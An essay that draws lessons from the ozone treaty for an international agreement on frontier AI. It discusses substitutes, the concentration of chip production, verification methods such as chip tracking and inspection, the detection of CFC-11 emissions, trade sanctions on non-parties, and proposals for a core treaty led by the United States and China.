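DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the ozone treaty "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". She credits the negotiators with acting when no substitute was obvious and any substitute was likely to be expensive. But she also describes ways in which they were lucky. The scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than in comparable problems, governments could fairly easily align the main producers' interests with a phaseout, and the chemicals were specific, man-made and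 limited in their uses. The condition of limited uses fits AI worst, since frontier models are valuable because they have so many uses.

### The trouble with HFCs

The chemical companies wanted replacements similar enough to CFCs to work in similar equipment, and they chose two families, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone than CFCs, while HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. Both trap heat. Falkner writes that officials and companies were so keen to get replacements to market that they largely ignored warnings that these chemicals might need regulation too.

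The parties brought HCFCs under the treaty in 1992. HFCs took longer because they did not harm the ozone layer, which the treaty existed to protect. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limiting them, and in October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to reduce HFCs in steps, though not to zero. By one estimate, phasing out HFCs could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. As of January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment. DuPont, which had spent years developing HFCs, came to support phasing them out.

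Replacing CFCs was the right decision even for the climate, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, but hydrocarbons were a better substitute for some uses. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace arranged for a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. German manufacturers opposed the idea at first but later adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbons had 90% of the country's household market. American safety rules kept them out of the United States. The chemical companies had no reason to promote a coolant that would displace their own, so a treaty that lets existing producers choose the substitute may end up with the one that most benefits those producers.

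### What could replace frontier AI

People bought CFCs to keep food cold or clean circuit boards, and they did not care whether the chemical contained chlorine. Chemists could therefore remove the harmful part and still give customers what they had paid for. Buyers of frontier AI, by contrast, often want a system that can do many kinds of work with little supervision. A treaty would limit that general ability because it also makes the system dangerous if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

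Narrow systems, built for one kind of task, are one possible substitute. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose leaving them unrestricted and give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples. Narrow systems would preserve some of the most valuable uses of AI, particularly in science, but they would be a poor replacement for a company that wants one system to write its software, answer its customers and plan its research. They can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, recount how a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Like HFCs, a narrow system could avoid the danger a treaty was written to address but pose a different one.

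Yoshua Bengio has proposed another candidate, which he calls "Scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with estimates of its own uncertainty, but it would have no goals and take no actions. This is closer to a true substitute, because it could keep much of the general knowledge that makes frontier models useful. It would suit a researcher who wants to know which experiment to run, but not a business that wants the work done for it. Such a business could build a simple program to carry out the system's answers, which would restore much of the agency the design had removed. A truthful answer about how to make a weapon would also be dangerous even if the system had no goals.

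MAGIC is a proposal for a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. All other developers would have to stay below a limit on training compute, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The institution would work on safer AI systems and share the benefits among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, saying that the world moved from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". They don't mention that HFCs warm the climate, although the Kigali Amendment to phase them down had been adopted seven years earlier.

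The precedent also fits their plan badly because Benedick's mechanism depended on many companies racing to sell a replacement, while MAGIC would forbid everyone else to compete with it at the frontier. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and that the safer designs they have in mind can't compete with today's opaque models once those get more computing power. They argue that a ban can give an inferior product time to improve, as restrictions on leaded petrol did for unleaded. That may work, but DuPont's chemists in 1986 already knew of compounds that would cool a refrigerator, whereas nobody has yet shown that a safer design can do what a frontier model does.

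Armed forces would be the hardest users to satisfy with a substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the major powers agreed to ban biological weapons, they had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological ones would add almost nothing as a deterrent. The United States accepted limits on missile defences when these did not work well, and withdrew from the treaty once they began to look practical. The ozone treaty is not a counterexample, since CFCs were not a weapon and their users could expect replacements.

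A few dozen treaties cannot prove that governments will never make an exception, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which kind of AI agreement is feasible. They add that a substitute might arise if developers learned to make one class of systems reliably do what was intended. A government that had those systems would have little reason to build riskier ones that were only modestly more capable. Governments might give up a small advantage in capability for safety, but the concession about MAGIC's safer designs suggests that the advantage could be large.

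### How concentrated production is

In September 2024, Tom Dlal celebrated the Montreal Protocol's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people working on AI risk. A commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were very few plants, and substitution was easy, and thought it a misleading guide to AI. Someone replied that AI is concentrated too, since only a handful of labs, all in one country, had frontier models, and that governments could therefore fairly easily pause them for a little while.

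AI production resembles CFC production more closely than the commenter allowed. Industrialised countries made nearly all CFCs, and AI production is even more concentrated at one point, the equipment for making chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. They estimated that the computing for a frontier model cost around $100 million, and found that almost all the major developers were American, Chinese or British. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. The reply on the forum was therefore right that production is concentrated, but too confident that a single country would be enough, since a lasting limit would also need China.

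A refrigerator factory that has used up its CFCs must buy more, so closing the chemical plants eventually ends the supply. But if a treaty stopped all AI training, people could still use the models they had already downloaded or stolen. A trained model is a computer file of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

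Chips are more like CFCs than software is, because somebody has to manufacture every one. They are also much harder to make than CFCs. Producers in Mexico, India, China and South Africa were beginning to compete with DuPont, GESDA reports, while no newcomer could quickly copy ASML's machines. This is a good reason for a treaty to control chips instead of software. But chips already in data centres would keep working after production stopped, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that restrictions would be very hard to agree on if ordinary economies also depended on the chips needed for advanced AI.

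Whether the few producers in a concentrated industry support limits also depends on what they stand to lose or gain. CFCs brought in about 0.5% of the revenue of Hoechst, the largest German producer, and DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other line of business. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a company to favour limits when it is unsure of winning the race, and to lose interest as it becomes more confident. DuPont, by contrast, supported a limit because it was confident of winning the market that the limit would create. An AI treaty could try to produce the same incentive by exempting systems that met a demanding safety standard, which would reward the company best at building them. Its competitors would probably suspect that the standard had been written for its benefit. In 1986, European producers similarly suspected that DuPont had secretly made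 a breakthrough in substitutes.

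## Verification, trade measures and who joins

Rivals who suspect each other of hidden advantages will comply with a treaty only if they can tell whether the others are complying. The ozone treaty's official checks are weak because they rely on each party to report to the secretariat how much of each controlled chemical it made, imported and exported.

### Self-reporting and the black market

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Production excludes chemicals that are recycled, destroyed or used up in making other chemicals. Officials can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, but this comparison cannot detect CFCs that a factory makes secretly and sells in its own country.

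Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a party can submit evidence of another's violation or report itself, and the secretariat can raise a problem it notices. The case goes to a committee of ten parties, which meets twice a year and looks for "an amicable solution". When one party complains about another, up to six months may pass before the secretariat sends the committee the file. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

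The committee then makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides what to do. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* begins with technical and financial help. Cautions come next, and the last resort is to suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as trading rights. A government that expects help has a reason to report its own violations. According to the Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Israel reported in 2025 that it had consumed 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs the year before, against a limit of 1.6, and said it was working on a plan to get back under the limit. The political scientist David Victor, in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, judged that after six years the committee had already made the treaty significantly more effective.

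Smugglers do not report their trade, and the 1998 edition of Benedick's book describes black markets in banned CFCs. The treaty's timetable helps explain these markets. From 1996 industrialised countries could not make or import new CFCs for most uses, but people there still owned refrigerators and air conditioners that ran on them, and factories in developing countries could legally go on making CFCs for years. Recycled CFCs did not count as production, so a smuggler could also gain by passing off new ones as recycled. The treaty now requires parties to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals, and the first licensing systems were due by 2000.

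### The CFC-11 emissions

Scientists discovered the most serious known violation by measuring the air. According to the parties' reports, CFC production had ended by the start of 2010. Old foam and appliances were still leaking CFC-11, but with no new supply its concentration should have started to fall faster. Instead, its decline had slowed by 2013.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA announced that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, which suggested that somebody was making it again. The team could detect the rise because two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites, and scientists know roughly how quickly the atmosphere destroys it. If the concentration falls more slowly than that rate predicts, new emissions must be adding to it.

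Finding the source took another year. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and scientists used wind data to trace the air back to its origin. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed about 7,000 extra tonnes a year to eastern China. That was 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Most of eastern China's increase came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

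NOAA (2021) gives these estimates of average annual emissions, in tonnes:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each global estimate could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, but both networks found the same rise and fall. After the 2018 announcement, the parties called for immediate action and China promised stricter enforcement and inspections. Gizmodo reported that Chinese authorities had seized CFCs and made arrests. In NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and thought the treaty appeared to have passed.

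The treaty probably helped reduce CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, although it may not account for the whole decline. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, date the fall in production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the publicity. They say only that "perhaps" the reporting and the Chinese response prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Nobody has identified the source of the remaining extra emissions, because too few monitoring stations were close enough. The secret producers also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, probably in insulating foam, which will leak for years.

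About five years passed between the first sign of trouble and the public announcement. The delay did little damage to the ozone layer because a few years of extra emissions from one region add only slightly to the chlorine already in the air.

### Finding a forbidden training run

An AI treaty would need much more intrusive checks than the ozone treaty has, because a forbidden training run would not release a gas that foreign scientists could collect. Satellites and power records can help to detect the run's heat and heavy electricity use, but these show only that a data centre is busy.

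The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the available methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes many of them in a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

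1. Chip tracking. Within 120 days, each party would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, and owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Governments could start soon. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.
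2. Data-centre inspection. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips might eventually prove their own location by how quickly they answer servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer. Chips secure enough to resist a hostile government may take two to five years to develop.
3. Checks on chip use. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the work that a data centre declares, but they would need computers that both sides trust with their secrets. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would allow the second and hinder the first. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Another device, a tamper-proof processor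 that monitors the chip beside it, could take almost two years to design and test.
4. Whistleblowers and interviews. These need no new technology, and arms control offers precedents. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so investigators could hope to talk to many of them.

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 still needed years of development. Until they are ready, the draft treaty would require switching off any chips that inspectors cannot check. Governments would also want to shield military and intelligence computers from foreigners. The draft allows lighter inspection of these sites, even though a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project there.

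Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would weaken the first three methods. By the calculation in the draft treaty, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single small cluster outside the system is not very dangerous. But a government that secretly linked 100 such clusters could reach that total in about a week if it lost no efficiency. The draft would forbid this, but inspectors would have to find clusters of about the size that Scher and colleagues consider hardest to find. Whistleblowers would matter more, since such a project would need many people.

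Better algorithms would weaken chip tracking even if inspectors found every large cluster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years the same result would take 1/27 of the computation, and a job that once needed 16 chips would need less than one. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. The draft therefore restricts research too. Governments would have to enforce that mainly through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers don't need a data centre until they test a new idea.

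The ozone treaty's procedure would also be much too slow. At the efficiency assumed for the small cluster, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors would have to be on site already or be able to stop the chips remotely.

Even perfect control of training would not stop people from using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new system than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 it was not obvious to them that existing models could contribute much to that research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today would need more monitoring of everyday use than their draft provides.

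Governments would also have to agree on what the evidence meant. Scientists from several countries published the CFC-11 measurements, and Chinese researchers co-wrote the 2021 regional study. Evidence of a secret training run, however, might come from an American or Chinese spy agency, which would be reluctant to reveal how it knew.

### What it costs to stay out

Verification applies only to countries that have joined. The ozone negotiators also restricted trade with non-parties, because CFC factories could otherwise move to countries outside the treaty and sell to everyone else.

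From 1990, parties could not import the original eight chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them either. Exports to non-parties also stopped reducing a party's official consumption, so a country that made 100 tonnes and sent 40 to a non-party would be counted as consuming 100 tonnes rather than 60. The parties agreed to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of these from non-parties. They also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A country that refused to join could escape the trade bans if the parties determined that it was fully complying with the limits.

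Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, explains why the trade measures mattered to developing countries. Most relied on imports for products made with CFCs, so they risked losing their supply, and those that hoped to export such products risked losing customers. But she thought the measures had serious gaps. The bans on products would come late, any party could opt out of them by objecting to the list of products, and it was unclear whether they were legal under world trade rules.

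The economist Scott Barrett considers trade measures central to the treaty's success. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits it partly to "credible sanctions". Without them, a country could have stayed out, avoided the cost of replacing CFCs and still benefited from the ozone layer others were protecting. The trade measures made staying out more expensive as the treaty grew, because outsiders had fewer countries to trade with. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries were all but forced to join.

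A simple example shows how the tipping point works. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out of the treaty, and its trade losses from staying out are 10 times the share of countries that have joined. If 20% have joined, it loses 2 and comes out 1 ahead, so it stays out. If half have joined, it loses 5 and would do better to join. The savings and losses are equal when 30% have joined. Above that share, joining is the better choice, and each new member increases the losses for countries still outside. But if membership starts below 30%, members have a reason to leave, and the treaty collapses.

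Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared problem produces at best a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects the others to do. The countries that made nearly all CFCs were negotiating the ozone treaty, so it started with well over the share of CFC trade needed to make other countries want to join. An AI treaty would need the main chip suppliers among its first members to have the same effect.

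The threat must also be believable. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, since countries that cut off trade also hurt themselves. Losing some CFC sales cost companies little, especially those preparing to sell the replacements. Refusing to sell AI chips to a large economy would cost the sellers far more.

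### Denying chips to outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues copies the logic of the ozone trade bans, although its stated precedents are mainly arms control treaties and export controls. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while requests to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties would normally be refused. Non-parties could still rent computing power from members, whose chips would be under inspection, but members could withdraw this access. Scher and colleagues present legal access to chips as an incentive to join.

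Josephine Schwab, who has written about what AI governance can learn from climate policy, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty. She wants an AI treaty to penalize opting out through conditions on market access or rules on legal liability. The ozone treaty had no separate penalty for leaving, but a country that withdrew would become a non-party and face the trade bans. Against a country that already has its own chips, threatening to restrict market access may work better than threatening to withhold chips, provided that the country wants to sell AI services abroad.

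The United States already restricts chips, but for a different purpose. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. The developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

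Denying a country chips can hurt it. But the ozone treaty's trade bans ended for any country that joined, whereas the United States acted alone in restricting chip exports to China, which cannot lift the restrictions by joining a treaty. China's obvious response is to make more of its own chips. The restrictions could still help a later agreement, because the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. Scher and Thiergart also note that export controls keep computing power in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to agree.

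In the numerical example, the threat would fail if a country could make most of its own chips. Its trade losses might then be only 2 times the share of countries inside the treaty, so even after everyone else had joined, it would lose 2 but save 3 by staying out. It would also stay out if its losses remained at 10 but it expected a military advantage worth 12. The record of arms control suggests that major powers have not given up such advantages without a substitute. China has an emerging chip industry and fits both descriptions better than any other country outside the American alliance. It would therefore have to be a founding member, because other members could not pressure it into joining later.

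### How the other countries came in

Only 24 countries initially signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the rest joined over the following years. Negotiators who believe that every country signed in 1987, as people sometimes say, might wait for a worldwide consensus on AI that the ozone treaty did not have when it began.

Trade bans alone did not bring in the developing countries. They had more than three-quarters of the world's people but consumed less than 16% of its ozone-depleting chemicals, and Gallagher reports that they gave the 1987 agreement little support because they saw it as an obstacle to development. Several, including China, India, Brazil and Mexico, already made CFCs and could supply themselves. One projection had India's consumption growing 4.5-fold between 1990 and 2010 without restrictions.

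The original treaty let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year and stayed below that level. In 1990 the parties created what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer technology, along with training and advice. Donors and recipients had an equal say on the committee that ran it, whereas rich countries usually have more votes in development banks. China and India joined the treaty after this revision.

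The bargain also gave developing countries some leverage. The amended treaty acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. If these do not arrive, a country can notify the secretariat, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. India took this to mean that it could keep making CFCs if it did not get the technology to replace them. Developing countries wanted to make the substitutes themselves instead of buying them at a higher price.

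### A US–China core

An AI treaty could begin with even fewer countries. Scher and colleagues propose the United States and China as the initial members of its governing council. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would have that long to bring in other countries.

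An AI treaty could not offer poor countries a ten-year grace period, as the ozone treaty did. CFCs do damage in proportion to the amount released, so the ozone treaty could let poor countries use small quantities for longer. If a single dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, it would not matter that it came from a country with little computing power. However, most countries have no frontier developer to shut down, so joining would be a smaller sacrifice for them than giving up CFCs would have been for India. They would mainly have to accept inspections and give up the option of building such systems later.

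In return, the founders could offer access to AI for medicine, education and public services, along with supervised chips to run it on. Like the ozone fund, this would reward countries for taking the safer path, but it would leave them more dependent. Once an Indian manufacturer had learned to make a CFC substitute, nobody could take that knowledge away. Under the draft AI treaty, inspectors might rely on chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. A government would hesitate to run its hospitals on chips that Washington and Beijing could switch off. Countries would probably ask for seats on the council, guaranteed supplies, or models they could run themselves.

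Countries may be able to discuss such terms at the G20, which includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The last two could form a bargain in which countries accept inspection in return for access to AI. But a government would lose little by staying out unless the negotiators made that access conditional on joining.
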